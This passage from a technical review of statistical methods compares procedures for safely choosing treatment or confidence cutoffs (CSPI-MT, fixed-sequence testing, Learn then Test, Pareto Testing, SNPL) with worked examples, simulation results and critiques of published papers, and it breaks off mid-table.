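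The wider intervals greatly reduced the accuracy gain when more answers did help. With the better scorer, Skywork, no method did any harm, and always picking the best of 256 answers raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.11 percentage points. Simultaneous bounds raised it by 2.23 points with the doubly robust estimate but only 0.38 with the inverse-propensity estimate.

It would probably be better to keep the doubly robust estimate and drop the values of N with too little data. The weights depend only on the scores, so an analyst can calculate the effective sample size for each N before learning which answers are correct. Because this choice does not use the test outcomes, the error limit still applies to the remaining values.

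## Deciding which cutoffs to test and which to adopt

A longer list of candidates is more likely to include a good cutoff, but each added cutoff raises the critical value for all of them. Adding a weak candidate can therefore make a strong one fail. Cho and colleagues (KDD 2025) address this with CSPI-MT, a multiple-testing version of their single-cutoff procedure CSPI. It uses the selection data to build a short list of cutoffs, tests them all on the test data, and chooses among those that pass.

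### Building the list

CSPI-MT puts a random 20% of the cases in the selection data and the other 80% in the test data. It then has seven steps, and steps 1 to 5 use only the selection data:

1. Find the cutoff with the highest predicted chance of passing if tested alone, and put it on the list.
2. Keep as possible additions only the cutoffs whose estimated gain is at least as large as the first one's.
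3. Sort these by how strongly their estimates correlate with the first one's, with the highest correlation first.
4. For the next cutoff in that order, compute the joint critical value that the list would need with this cutoff on it. Use that value, the selection estimates and the size of the test data to predict a lower bound for every cutoff on the longer list.
5. Add the cutoff if all the predicted bounds are above zero, and otherwise leave it out. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no cutoffs remain.
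6. Compute simultaneous lower bounds for the list on the test data.
7. If no bound is above zero, keep the baseline. Otherwise, estimate the gains of the passing cutoffs again using all the data, and adopt the one with the largest estimate.

Step 1 picks the cutoff with the largest ratio of estimated gain to standard error, because the predicted chance of passing rises with that ratio. If the baseline treats nobody and the noise is equal at all scores, this cutoff never treats more people than the one with the largest estimated gain, because treating more people than that would lower the estimated gain and increase the standard error. The list therefore usually starts with a cutoff that treats fewer people and extends towards the one with the largest estimated gain.

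Step 2 drops cutoffs that have a smaller estimated gain than the first and appear no more likely to pass the safety test. Testing them would still raise the critical value.

Suppose the 2,500 selection cases in the invented trial gave the following estimates. The 30% and 40% rows are the same as in the earlier comparison of CSPI and High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI).

| Share treated | Estimated gain (selection data) | Expected standard error in the test | Gain ÷ standard error | Predicted chance of passing alone |
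|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 1.90 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.022 | 0.0089 | 2.46 | 79% |
| 30% | 0.025 | 0.0110 | 2.28 | 74% |
| 40% | 0.026 | 0.0126 | 2.06 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.0141 | 1.41 | 41% |

The top 20% has the best chance of passing, so it goes on the list first. Only the top 30% and the top 40% have larger estimated gains. The top 30% is more highly correlated with the top 20% (0.82 compared with 0.71), so it is considered next. Testing the top 20% and top 30% together requires a critical value of about 1.84. Both ratios are above that, so the top 30% goes on the list. Adding the top 40% raises the critical value to about 1.95. Its ratio is 2.06, so it goes on the list too.

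On the test data, the ratios for the top 20%, 30% and 40% are 2.24, 1.92 and 1.34. The critical value is 1.95, so only the top 20% passes, and the analyst adopts it. If the analyst had not tested the top 40%, the critical value would have been 1.84 and the top 30% would have passed too.

Step 5 has the same weakness as HCPI because it only checks whether the predicted bounds pass, whereas CSPI uses the chance of passing. It also ignores how much adding a cutoff lowers the other cutoffs' chances of passing. That reduction made the top 30% fail in this example.

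Like CSPI's predicted chances, the predicted bounds understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the noisy selection estimates were true values. Even with the ordinary critical value of 1.645, a cutoff with no effect has about a 21% chance of a positive predicted bound. Including such a cutoff makes the test weaker but not less safe, because the test data are new.

When the evidence is weak, CSPI-MT often tests only one cutoff. If the first cutoff's ratio is below 1.645, its predicted bound is already negative, and adding another cutoff would lower the bound further. CSPI-MT then tests the first cutoff alone, using the ordinary critical value.

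### Why the most similar cutoffs come first

The more closely a second cutoff's estimate is correlated with the first one's, the less it raises the critical value:

| Pair of cutoffs | Correlation | Critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 29% and top 30% | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| Top 20% and top 30% | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Top 20% and top 40% | 0.71 | 1.88 |
| Opposite sides of the baseline | 0 | 1.95 |

Cutoffs close to the first one also add little benefit, because they tend to fail in the same samples. On a fine grid, step 3 could fill the list with them. Each raises the critical value a little, and together they could keep out a more distant cutoff with a larger gain.

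An exhaustive search would compare every possible list. With 20 possible additions there are more than a million lists, and each needs its own critical value. CSPI-MT checks each addition once, so it needs only 20 checks, and it can reuse one set of simulated normal vectors for all of them. But it never removes a cutoff from the list, so it can miss a better combination. (The paper's text describes the search as stopping at the first addition that makes a bound negative, whereas its pseudocode skips that cutoff and tries the rest. Either version is safe.)

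For nested cutoffs, an analyst may not need to use data to choose which ones to test. Suppose the true gain from treating the top 20% is 0.020 and the analyst has 12,500 cases. If CSPI-MT selects the three cutoffs listed above, the top 20% has a 61% chance of passing on the 10,000 test cases. If the analyst instead tests all five candidates on all 12,500 cases, that chance is 65%. Even if the analyst tests every whole percentage from 10% to 50%, it is 58%.

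The 61% figure also holds only if the top 20% is on the list, and a noisy selection sample may leave it off. Choosing the list from data probably helps more when there are many candidates and they are only weakly correlated, for example when some of them affect very small groups. Cho and colleagues did not compare CSPI-MT with a fixed grid.

### Choosing among the cutoffs that pass

Step 7 uses the selection data a second time. This doesn't affect safety, because the list still depends only on the selection data, and simultaneous bounds allow any choice among the cutoffs that pass.

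This argument needs the bounds to hold jointly, and the paper's formal guarantee, Proposition 2, does not say that they do. It states that, in large samples,

Pr[ τ(ci) < L(ci) ] ≤ γ for each cutoff ci on the list.

Ordinary bounds with a critical value of 1.645 also satisfy this, but using five of them gave a familywise error rate of 13%. For the procedure to work, γ must limit the chance that at least one bound on the list fails.

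The mistake seems to be only in the wording. The proof relies on the sup-t band, which covers all the true gains together, and Cho and colleagues state the joint version in their later paper on text messages.

The pseudocode for building the list has a more dangerous error in its heading, which places this search on the test data. The pseudocode's inputs show that the search belongs on the selection data. An analyst who followed the heading would choose and test cutoffs on the same cases, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

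The winner's curse still inflates the estimated gain from step 7, even though that estimate uses all the data, because building the list, testing it and making the final choice all favour cutoffs whose estimates are high by chance. The stricter critical value adds to the bias. With a critical value of 1.95, the top 20% passes only if its test estimate is above 0.0174. If its true gain were 0.010, any passing estimate would be at least 74% too high, compared with at least 47% in an ordinary test of one cutoff.

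The analyst can instead report the lower bound from the test data, which is about 0.003 for the top 20% in the example. Recomputing that bound with all the data would be invalid, because the analyst used the selection data to help choose the list.

Other procedures choose differently among the cutoffs that pass. Suppose the list had been only the top 20% and the top 30%, with a critical value of 1.84. Both pass, with lower bounds of 0.0035 and 0.0008. CSPI-MT adopts the top 30% because its estimated gain over all 12,500 cases is larger, at 0.0218 compared with 0.0204. The rule that Schweisthal and colleagues use for Best-of-N sampling takes the largest lower bound, so it would adopt the top 20%. Sawarni and colleagues try their boldest candidate first and stop at the first one that passes, so they would also adopt the top 30%.

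All three choices have the same error limit. An analyst who cares about the average gain would naturally choose the candidate with the largest estimate, while choosing the one with the largest lower bound allows a stronger claim about the policy adopted. The difference shrinks as the sample grows. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that their rule also ends up choosing the best candidate on the list, because the margins for error shrink towards zero.

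### Three simulations and a French jobs trial

Cho and colleagues compared CSPI and CSPI-MT with two versions of HCPI, which they adapted to test differences from the baseline. The version with Hoeffding's bound was too conservative to adopt any of the better cutoffs, so the useful comparison is with the version that used the inverse-propensity estimate and a t-test.

The three simulated settings had scores spread evenly between −2 and 2, and half of the people received the treatment. They differed in how the average effect of treatment depended on the score:

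| Setting | Average effect of treatment | Baseline | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to the score | Treat nobody | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 at scores of 1.5 or more, −2 at −1.5 or less, otherwise 0 | Treat everyone | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.25 at every score | Treat nobody | 0 |

The researchers tried 10 error limits between 1% and 20% in settings 1 and 2 and 20 limits in setting 3, with 500 runs for each limit. In setting 1, every cutoff strictly between −2 and 2 is better than the baseline, and in setting 2, about 94% of the cutoffs in that range are. A high pass rate in these two settings is therefore good and carries little risk of error.

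The fourth data set came from a randomised trial of job counselling with 33,797 unemployed people in France. The treatment was a publicly run programme, the control group had a privately run one, and the outcome was whether the person found work within six months. The researchers used age as the score, and their baseline was to give nobody the public programme. For each run they drew 25,000 people from the data with replacement. The true gains are unknown in real data, so they estimated them from another resample of the same trial.

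With an error limit of 5%, CSPI and CSPI-MT both passed more than twice as often in settings 1 and 2 as HCPI with the t-test, and about 50% more often on the jobs data. At the smallest error limits, both had at least four times the average gain of HCPI, and they kept an advantage at the higher limits.

### How much comes from testing several cutoffs

Most of the advantage over HCPI can't come from multiple testing, because CSPI, which tests only one cutoff, also more than doubled the pass rate. CSPI differs from HCPI in its estimator and in how it chooses the cutoff. The experiments did not include HCPI with the doubly robust estimate, so they do not show how much each difference contributed.

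A calculation from the simulation's design gives an idea of the estimator's share. Take the best cutoff in setting 1, which treats everyone with a positive score, and test it alone:

| Total cases | Error limit | Chance of passing, doubly robust | Chance of passing, inverse-propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 5% | 93% | 58% |
| 12,000 | 1% | 78% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 35% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 14% | 6% |

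For the same cutoff, the better estimator multiplies the pass rate by 1.6 to 1.9 at the 5% limit and by about 2.5 at the 1% limit. HCPI also has to choose its cutoff from the noisier estimates, which should widen the gap. These two effects could explain most of the reported differences, including why the differences were largest at the strictest limits.

Conditions in the simulations favoured the doubly robust estimate, because the outcomes depended linearly on the covariates and the researchers predicted them with linear regression, so the model had the correct form. The advantage was smaller on the jobs data, where they used gradient-boosted classifiers (a machine learning method that combines many small decision trees). Cho and colleagues say that the improvement over HCPI depends largely on how well the models predict outcomes. With weak predictors, the improvement is likely to be less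 than a doubling.

CSPI-MT and CSPI use the same estimator. CSPI-MT had its largest advantage over CSPI in setting 2, where treatment has no effect on average over most of the score range. Every cutoff from −1.5 to 1.5 has the same gain of 0.25, because it withdraws treatment from everyone whom treatment harms on average and from nobody whom treatment helps on average. But the estimate is much noisier for a cutoff of 1.5 than for one of −1.5, because it changes treatment for 87.5% of people rather than 12.5%. With 12,000 cases and a 5% limit, a cutoff of −1.5 would pass 93% of the time if tested alone, and a cutoff of 1.5 only 32%.

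CSPI can easily pick a poor cutoff from this flat stretch, because a selection estimate that is too high by chance raises both the estimated gain and the predicted chance of passing. In one of the paper's simulated samples, CSPI's cutoff failed the test, while CSPI-MT found at least one that passed.

But some of CSPI-MT's advantage may come from its starting point. Step 1 selects the cutoff most likely to pass, regardless of the size of the gain, and in setting 2 that cutoff should usually be near −1.5. A procedure that tested only this first cutoff would also benefit from this starting point and could use the ordinary critical value. Cho and colleagues did not test such a procedure, so it is still uncertain how much testing several cutoffs contributes.

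They recommend CSPI as a simple method that needs little computation and improved on HCPI throughout. They suggest CSPI-MT for noisy data where the score is only loosely related to the treatment effect and many people hardly respond to treatment.

### Error rates when every change does harm

All the procedures with a safety test stayed within the error limit in setting 3. With 500 runs, the simulation error at the 5% limit is about one percentage point, so a true rate of 8 or 9% would have shown up clearly.

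This is good evidence against a gross failure, but a fairly easy test of the multiple-testing correction. The treatment does enough harm to pull the estimates below zero, so false passes are rare even without a correction. With 12,000 cases, an ordinary 5% test of treating the top half would pass only 0.8% of the time. A treatment with almost no effect would be harder to guard against, because each ordinary test would pass close to 5% of the time.

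If the sample size was 2,000, as stated in the chart's caption, the same ordinary test would pass 2.5% of the time. Staying below the limit would then be somewhat stronger evidence, and would also show that the normal approximation works in smaller samples, at least with normally distributed noise. The researchers have published the script that produces the chart, so readers can check which sample size it uses.

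## Testing cutoffs in an order fixed in advance

With fixed-sequence testing, an analyst can test several cutoffs at the ordinary critical value of 1.645 and still keep the familywise error rate at 5%. The analyst writes down an order for the cutoffs before seeing the test data, tests them in that order, and stops at the first failure. Each test uses the full error limit γ. The analyst can adopt any cutoff that passed before the stop, and keeps the baseline if the first cutoff fails.

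### Why stopping at the first failure is enough

Let c* be the first cutoff in the order that is worse than the baseline. Every cutoff before c* is better than the baseline, so passing one of those is never an error. The procedure reaches the cutoffs after c* only if c* itself has passed. Any error therefore requires c* to pass, and

Pr(at least one worse cutoff passes) ≤ Pr(c* passes) ≤ γ.

Nobody knows which cutoff c* is, but it depends only on the order and the true gains, so it is fixed before the test data are seen. An ordinary test of c* is therefore enough to control the error, regardless of the number of cutoffs or the correlations between their estimates.

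In the invented trial, the five estimates are 2.21, 2.24, 1.92, 1.34 and 0.71 standard errors above zero. If the analyst starts with the smallest group, the top 10%, 20% and 30% pass, the top 40% fails, and the analyst stops. If the analyst starts with the largest group, the top 50% fails and the analyst keeps the baseline.

If the top 50% fails, an analyst who started there can't go on to test the top 40% and then the top 30% without a correction, because continuing after a failure brings back the 13% familywise error rate of testing all five cutoffs. Trying the opposite order after the first one fails is also an error, because when no cutoff has a real gain, at least one of the top 10% and the top 50% passes about 9% of the time.

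The analyst can adopt a new policy only if the first cutoff tested passes. If the true gains equal the trial's estimates, a scan that starts with the smallest group, the top 10%, adopts a new policy 72% of the time. Simultaneous bounds for all five candidates do so about 70% of the time. The top 20% passes 61% of the time in the scan, compared with 55% under simultaneous bounds.

A bad order lowers the chance of adopting a new policy much more. Suppose the score is useless for ranking and treatment helps everyone by 0.05 on average. The true gain is then 0.005 from treating the top 10% and 0.025 from treating the top 50%. A scan that starts with the top 10% leads to a new policy only 20% of the time, compared with 55% for one that starts with the top 50%.

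Passing also supports a weaker claim than it does with simultaneous bounds. The analyst can say that the top 30% has a gain above zero, but not that its gain is at least 0.0030, the ordinary lower bound. If all five true gains were large, all five cutoffs would nearly always pass and the analyst could choose any of them, but the chance that at least one of their ordinary bounds is too high would again be 13%.

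### Several starting points

An analyst who is unsure where to start can choose several starting points and divide the error limit γ equally among them. A separate scan runs forward from each starting point and stops at its first failure. With m starting points, each scan has an error rate of at most γ/m, so the total error rate is at most γ.

Suppose the analyst starts one scan at the top 10% and another at the top 30%, each with an error limit of 2.5%. The critical value for each is 1.96. The first scan passes the top 10% and the top 20%, then fails at the top 30%, whose ratio is 1.92. The second scan fails immediately at the top 30%.

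In one refinement, when a cutoff passes, its share of the limit moves to the next one and adds to any share that one already has. Here the top 10% passes, so its 2.5% moves to the top 20%. The top 20% also passes, so the 2.5% moves to the top 30%. The top 30% now has 5%, so its critical value falls to 1.645 and it passes.

| Procedure | Critical value | Cutoffs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group first | 1.645 | 10%, 20%, 30% |
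| Largest group first | 1.645 | None |
| Starting points at 10% and 30% | 1.96 | 10%, 20% |
| The same, handing on the limit | 1.96, then 1.645 | 10%, 20%, 30% |
| Simultaneous bounds | 2.12 | 10%, 20% |
| Bonferroni | 2.33 | None |

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, put all these procedures into one framework. Their aim is to choose a setting for a trained model, such as a cutoff, so that some risk stays below a limit. The framework has three steps:

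1. For each candidate setting, state the null hypothesis that its risk is above the limit.
2. Compute a valid p-value for each hypothesis, meaning one that falls below any number u with probability at most u when the hypothesis is true.
3. Apply any procedure that controls the familywise error rate, and choose freely among the settings whose hypotheses it rejects.

For a safety test, the null hypothesis is that the gain is zero or less, and the p-value from the normal approximation is 1 − Φ(τ̂(c)/standard error). This p-value is 0.027 for the top 30%. Step 3 can use Bonferroni, Holm, fixed-sequence testing or the version that passes on the limit, which the paper calls sequential graphical testing. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper also gives p-values that are valid at every sample size.

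A simulation tested the framework on a risk that falls and then rises as the setting changes, with 1,000 settings and 5,000 cases. At a risk limit of 15%, fixed-sequence testing found acceptable settings, but Bonferroni found none. Fixed-sequence testing presumably used several starting points, since a scan from either end would have failed at once. At a limit of 20%, the two methods did equally well.

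Angelopoulos and colleagues also state that the error rate of a single scan equals the probability that the first bad setting passes. This is exact only if every earlier setting is certain to pass. Otherwise the scan sometimes stops before reaching the bad setting, so the error rate is lower.

### When a stricter cutoff can only lower the risk

Some risks never increase as the cutoff gets stricter. Suppose a language model shows an answer only if its confidence is above a cutoff, and the risk is the share of all questions for which it shows a wrong answer. Raising the cutoff only withholds answers, so it can't increase this risk. A single boundary therefore separates the safe, higher cutoffs from the unsafe, lower ones.

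The analyst can start with the strictest cutoff and loosen it until one fails the test. The analyst can choose an unsafe cutoff only if the first unsafe one passes, which happens with probability at most γ, so testing several cutoffs requires no correction. An earlier method, risk-controlling prediction sets, also relies on the risk moving in only one direction. It returns a set of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and a larger set is never more likely to miss the right one.

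The share of wrong answers among those shown is a different risk, and it can go up as the cutoff rises. If 10 of the 100 most confident answers are wrong, and 8 of those 10 are among the top 50, a stricter cutoff that shows only the top 50 raises the error rate from 10% to 16%. Fixed-sequence testing is still valid, because its proof doesn't require the risk to move in one direction. In *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*, Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2022) apply it to recommender systems. They start with very short lists and lengthen them until they can no longer show that the average share of poor items is below the limit.

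The gain over a baseline usually rises and then falls as more people are treated. If the baseline treats nobody and the score ranks people well, the gain starts at zero, grows as the cutoff includes people who benefit, and shrinks once it includes people the treatment harms. In the invented trial, the estimated gain peaks at 30%.

This makes the shortcut unreliable when the scan starts at the strict end. When the risk is the share of questions answered wrongly, the strictest cutoff has a risk of zero, so far below the limit that it passes the test easily. But when the test is for a gain, the cutoffs nearest the baseline have a true gain just above zero, which is hard to distinguish from the zero gain that the test has to rule out. If treating the top 0.1% improves their outcomes by 0.14 on average, that cutoff passes only about 8% of the time with 10,000 test cases, so a scan that starts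 there will almost always stop at its first test.

A pass at one cutoff also doesn't show that the neighbouring cutoffs are safe. If risk only falls as the cutoff tightens, proving one cutoff safe proves every stricter one safe. But the score may rank people badly, so treating the top 10% can be worse than treating nobody even if treating the top 50% is better.

### Learning the order from separate data

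The analyst can use any data except the test data to set the order. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this split fixed-sequence testing. In the invented trial, the analyst could sort the five cutoffs by the ratio of gain to standard error in the 2,500 selection cases, which gives the order 20%, 30%, 40%, 10%, 50%. On the test data, the top 20% and the top 30% pass at a critical value of 1.645 and the top 40% fails, so the analyst can adopt the top 30%. With CSPI-MT, the critical value on the same data was 1.95, and only the top 20% passed.

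A learned sequence adopts a new policy exactly as often as a test of its first cutoff alone, and the later tests only give it a chance to find a larger gain. CSPI-MT, by contrast, can still adopt another cutoff when the first one fails. Cho and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so it isn't clear which would do better in their noisy settings.

With several settings to tune, there may be thousands of combinations and no obvious order. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) had to choose among 6,480 combinations of three cutoffs that reduce a language model's computation. The cutoffs determine which words the model drops, how early it stops computing, and which of its components it leaves out. The goal was to find the combination that used the least computation while losing no more than a chosen amount of accuracy.

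Pareto Testing first uses one part of the data to discard every combination of cutoffs that another combination beats on both accuracy and computation. It ranks the rest from strongest to weakest evidence that they meet the accuracy limit, then tests them in that order on the other part of the data, stopping at the first failure. It then picks the combination that uses the least computation among those that passed.

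The researchers tested the method on five text classification tasks, with permitted accuracy losses from 2.5 to 20 percentage points and a 10% limit on the chance of exceeding the permitted loss. It found combinations that needed less computation than those from split fixed-sequence testing, on every task and at every permitted loss. Split fixed-sequence testing sorts by evidence alone, which puts many combinations with similar accuracy next to each other, including ones that need a lot of computation, and any of them can end the scan. Choosing a combination without a multiple-testing correction exceeded the permitted loss more than 10% of the time.

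Discarding the beaten candidates has less effect for a single cutoff. In the invented trial, it would remove the top 10% and the top 50%, because the top 20% has both a larger estimated gain and stronger evidence, but the scan would still end at the same cutoff.

### A risk limit is not a comparison with the current policy

Most papers in this area describe ways to keep a risk below a limit that the user sets. A cutoff can meet this limit and still be worse than the current system. If the current system gives wrong answers 5% of the time, a new cutoff with a 9% error rate passes a test against a 10% limit. A system that never answers also passes because it makes no mistakes, so these papers also report how many questions the system answers.

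Pareto Testing comes closer to a safety test because it measures the accuracy lost relative to the full model. But it only requires the loss to stay within a tolerance, and its loss measure can't show an improvement. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues count the cases that the full model gets right and the lower-compute model gets wrong, and ignore the reverse. Suppose a lower-compute model corrects the full model's errors in 6% of cases but makes new errors in 4%. It is 2 percentage points more accurate, but its measured loss is 4%, so it would fail with a tolerance of 2.5%. No model could pass with a tolerance of zero.

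To use the framework as a safety test, the analyst must count wins as well as losses. The loss for each case becomes the baseline's outcome minus the candidate's, which is negative when the candidate does better, and the limit becomes zero. If the p-value requires losses between 0 and 1, the analyst can shift and rescale the losses and the limit together. For example, if losses range from −1 to 1, a limit of zero becomes one half.

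### Confidence cutoffs for language models

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Bonferroni with several starting points on real answers. They had GPT-5 mini answer the 14,267 questions in PopQA, many of them about obscure facts, and state its confidence in each answer. If the model declined, they asked for its best guess, so that every question had an answer and a confidence.

The system then shows only the answers above a confidence cutoff, and the risk is the share of shown answers that are wrong. The researchers used 20% of the questions, about 2,850, to choose among 101 cutoffs, and the other 80% to check the result. Bonferroni splits an overall error limit of 5% across all the cutoffs, which leaves about 0.05% for each. Splitting it across scans from ten starting points leaves 0.5% for each scan.

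They repeated this for three prompts. Prompt A announced a point for a correct answer and a penalty of a point for a wrong one. Prompt B added 0.4 points for saying "I don't know". The I-CALM prompt also added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. At a risk limit of 20%, the systems showed these shares of the answers in the checking data:

| Prompt | Bonferroni | Ten starting points |
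|---|---|---|
| A | 19.7% | 23.2% |
| B | 25.2% | 27.0% |
| I-CALM | 16% | 0% |

For prompts A and B, the scans allowed a few more answers, and the error rates of 15% and 18% stayed below the limit. For the I-CALM prompt, the scans found no acceptable cutoff, although Bonferroni did. The paper says this prompt "still returns reject-all" with several starting points, which overlooks the 16% that Bonferroni had allowed.

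This can happen even though each scan uses a less strict test than Bonferroni's. The cutoff that Bonferroni accepted, a confidence of 0.94, would have passed this test too, but no scan reached it. If the starting points were evenly spaced, as the researchers suggest, one was probably at a confidence of 1 and another near 0.9. Few answers have a confidence of almost 1, so the first scan may have failed for lack of data, while the second started at a cutoff that let in too many errors. Starting at the strictest cutoff with, say, 200 answers above it would have reduced this risk. The analyst can find that cutoff without looking at which answers are correct.

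At risk limits of 30% and 40%, the two methods differed by at most about two percentage points. At 10%, neither accepted any cutoff for any prompt.

Dong and Shinnou (2026) leave out the stopping rule in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their theorem covers a fixed list of cutoffs with a Bonferroni correction. They dropped the correction for their experiments, citing fixed-sequence testing. But their published algorithm tests every uncertainty score in the data as a cutoff, continues after failures, and returns the loosest cutoff that passed. Neither the theorem nor the fixed-sequence proof covers this procedure.

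The harm is probably modest when the error rate rises steadily as the cutoff loosens, because cutoffs far beyond the boundary will rarely pass the test. The experiments used seven language models, two question sets and 100 random splits of the data, and in most of them the average error rate was below the limit. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B answered 27.1% of the questions in CommonsenseQA incorrectly. With a risk limit of 10% and exact binomial bounds, the system showed 61% of its answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong.

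An average below the limit is only weak evidence that the guarantee holds, though, because the guarantee concerns how often the error rate exceeds the limit. In one of the harder settings, with a 5% limit, Vicuna-13B had an acceptable cutoff in only 14 of the 100 splits of CommonsenseQA, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. When cutoffs rarely pass the test, the ones that do tend to pass by luck. Starting at a cutoff with enough answers and stopping at the first failure would restore the guarantee without a Bonferroni correction.

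### Classifiers that can decline to decide

A classifier with two cutoffs assigns one class to scores above the upper cutoff and the other class to scores below the lower one, and leaves the cases in between undecided. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) require the error rate among decided cases to stay below a limit within each class, and try to leave as few cases undecided as possible.

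Every pair of cutoffs is a candidate, so there can be millions of pairs, and they have no natural order. Rava and Gang need neither an order nor a correction for the number of pairs. They prove that, within each class, a single random sequence is an upper bound on the evidence in favour of every pair that breaks the limit. Such a pair can pass only if the sequence crosses the critical value, and the probability of this can be calculated exactly. The joint critical value for simultaneous bounds is similar, since it also depends on how high one maximum is likely to go.

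They compared this method with two versions of Learn then Test, one using Holm's correction and the other using a fixed sequence whose order came from the training data. The main real data set was COMPAS, which covers 6,172 people in Florida and records whether each was known to have reoffended within two years. They split it at random 1,000 times into 500 people for training, 4,000 for choosing the cutoffs and 1,672 for checking. They also ran simulations with a 10% limit in each class. All the tests had an error limit of 5%.

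| Data | New method | Fixed sequence | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two overlapping normal distributions | 42.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| Simulation, two rings that touch but do not overlap | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| COMPAS, 25% limit | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| COMPAS, 30% limit | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |

The figures are the average shares of cases left undecided, so lower is better. In the first simulation, where the model had the correct form and the training data gave a reliable order, the fixed sequence did about as well as the new method. In the second, a flexible model learned from only 200 cases, and its training errors poorly predicted which pairs would pass on new data.

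On COMPAS, the fixed sequence did worse than even Holm's method. At the 25% limit, it left every case undecided in 342 of the 1,000 divisions, compared with one for the new method. An early failure ended the scan before it reached pairs that would have passed. The fixed sequence was still safe in the simulations, where it broke a limit in at most 0.66% of runs.

The new method does not apply directly to gains because it requires each decision to be either right or wrong, whereas the contributions to an estimated gain are weighted and can take many values. For a safety test, simultaneous bounds are the closest equivalent when the analyst does not trust any particular order for testing the cutoffs.

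## Using all the data for both choice and test

Holding back selection data makes the test less precise. The simplest way to avoid this is to fix the list of cutoffs before seeing any data and compute simultaneous bounds from every case. If the analyst had done this in the invented trial, all 12,500 cases would have gone into the test, with the usual joint critical value of 2.12 for the five candidates:

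| Share treated | Estimated gain (all cases) | Standard error | Simultaneous lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0136 | 0.0057 | 0.0016 |
| 20% | 0.0204 | 0.0080 | 0.0034 |
| 30% | 0.0218 | 0.0098 | 0.0010 |
| 40% | 0.0188 | 0.0113 | −0.0052 |
| 50% | 0.0120 | 0.0126 | −0.0148 |

Three cutoffs pass, compared with two on the 10,000 test cases alone. This approach works less well for a long list of policies that overlap little, because the critical value rises, reaching 3.28 with 100 independent candidates. Several newer methods are designed to use all the data without correcting for every candidate on the list.

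### Making the choice stable by adding noise

SNPL (safe noisy policy learning), the method that Cho and colleagues propose in their work on text messages, adds random noise to the choice of candidates. The idea comes from differential privacy, a field that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A selection procedure is ε-stable if, for any two data sets that differ in a single case and any set E of possible results,

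Pr(result from the first data set is in E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from the second is in E).

The probabilities here come only from the added noise. If ε is 0.001, replacing one case changes the probability of any choice by at most about 0.1%.

When no single case has much influence, the choice can't follow the luck in the sample very closely. Suppose the lower bounds for the chosen candidates would fail with probability at most γ′ on fresh data. A theorem from the privacy literature implies that, on the same data that the analyst used to choose, they fail with probability at most

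γ′ × exp( nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/δ)/2) ) + δ,

where δ is any number between zero and the error limit γ. Setting this equal to γ and solving for γ′ gives the stricter level that the bounds have to use:

γ′ = (γ − δ) × exp( −nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/δ)/2) ).

Take an error limit of 10%, δ = 0.01 and ε√n = 0.1. The two terms in the exponent are 0.005 and 0.163, so the exponential is 0.846 and γ′ is 0.09 × 0.846, or about 0.076. Choosing the best δ, about 0.001, raises it to 0.081. For a single normal bound, the critical value then rises from 1.28 to 1.40, which is a small price. Less noise costs more. With ε√n = 0.5, γ′ is only about 0.035. (Cho and colleagues suggest that values below 0.5 keep γ′ at roughly half the error limit or more, but at 0.5 the formula gives about a third.)

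### The noisy screen

SNPL uses this correction in five steps:

1. Draw a random threshold from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than the normal.
2. Go through the candidates one by one. For each, compute a lower bound for every protected outcome, take the lowest of these bounds, and add fresh Laplace noise to it.
3. Put the candidate on a short list if its noisy bound is above the noisy threshold. Stop when the list has η candidates.
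4. Compute simultaneous bounds for the short list at level γ′, this time without noise.
5. Among the candidates whose bounds are all above zero, adopt the one with the largest estimated gain in the main outcome. If there are none, keep the baseline.

SNPL is therefore a complete rule for adoption. It comes in a version with finite-sample bounds and one with large-sample bounds. (Anyone implementing it should use γ′ in the final check, where one line of the published pseudocode has the uncorrected level. The large-sample bounds also repeat the sign error in the algorithm for CSPI-MT.)

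The noise must be large enough to hide the influence of any one case. If B is the most that one case can change a lower bound, the noise on each candidate has a scale of 4ηB/ε, and the noise on the threshold has half that scale.

### The text-message study

The data came from a randomised trial of about 1.2 million cases at a large technology company, with a propensity of one half. The researchers used most of the cases to build 2,949 threshold policies, which left about 13,000 cases for choosing and testing. An acceptable policy had to raise user retention without increasing delivery costs by more than 50%. The error limit was 10%, and SNPL could short-list up to ten policies.

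Cho and colleagues compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction for all the policies and with data splits that used 25, 50 or 75% of the data to choose a policy. For each of several sample sizes, they drew 300 samples from the 13,000 cases. With finite-sample guarantees and 12,000 cases, SNPL adopted a new policy 99.3% of the time, while no alternative did so more than 34% of the time. SNPL's average gain was 2.5 times that of the best alternative. Its advantage was smaller with large-sample bounds. At 1,000 cases, SNPL adopted a new policy about 50% more often than the best alternative, but at 4,000 cases the Bonferroni correction had a larger average gain than SNPL.

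Neither SNPL nor Bonferroni ever adopted a policy that broke a constraint. The large-sample split that used 75% of the data for the choice had an error rate as high as 0.44 in samples of 500 or fewer, which left at most 125 cases for the test. That rate is a share of only the runs that adopted a policy, so the error rate across all runs exceeded the 10% limit only if the method adopted a policy in more than 23% of them.

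SNPL did much worse in a simulation with stronger signals. The candidates were cutoffs on five different scores, and the simulation used 1,000 cases and large-sample bounds. A policy had to improve one outcome and keep at least 90% of the baseline's value on another.

| Method | Pass rate, 2,500 policies | Average gain | Pass rate, 500 policies | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
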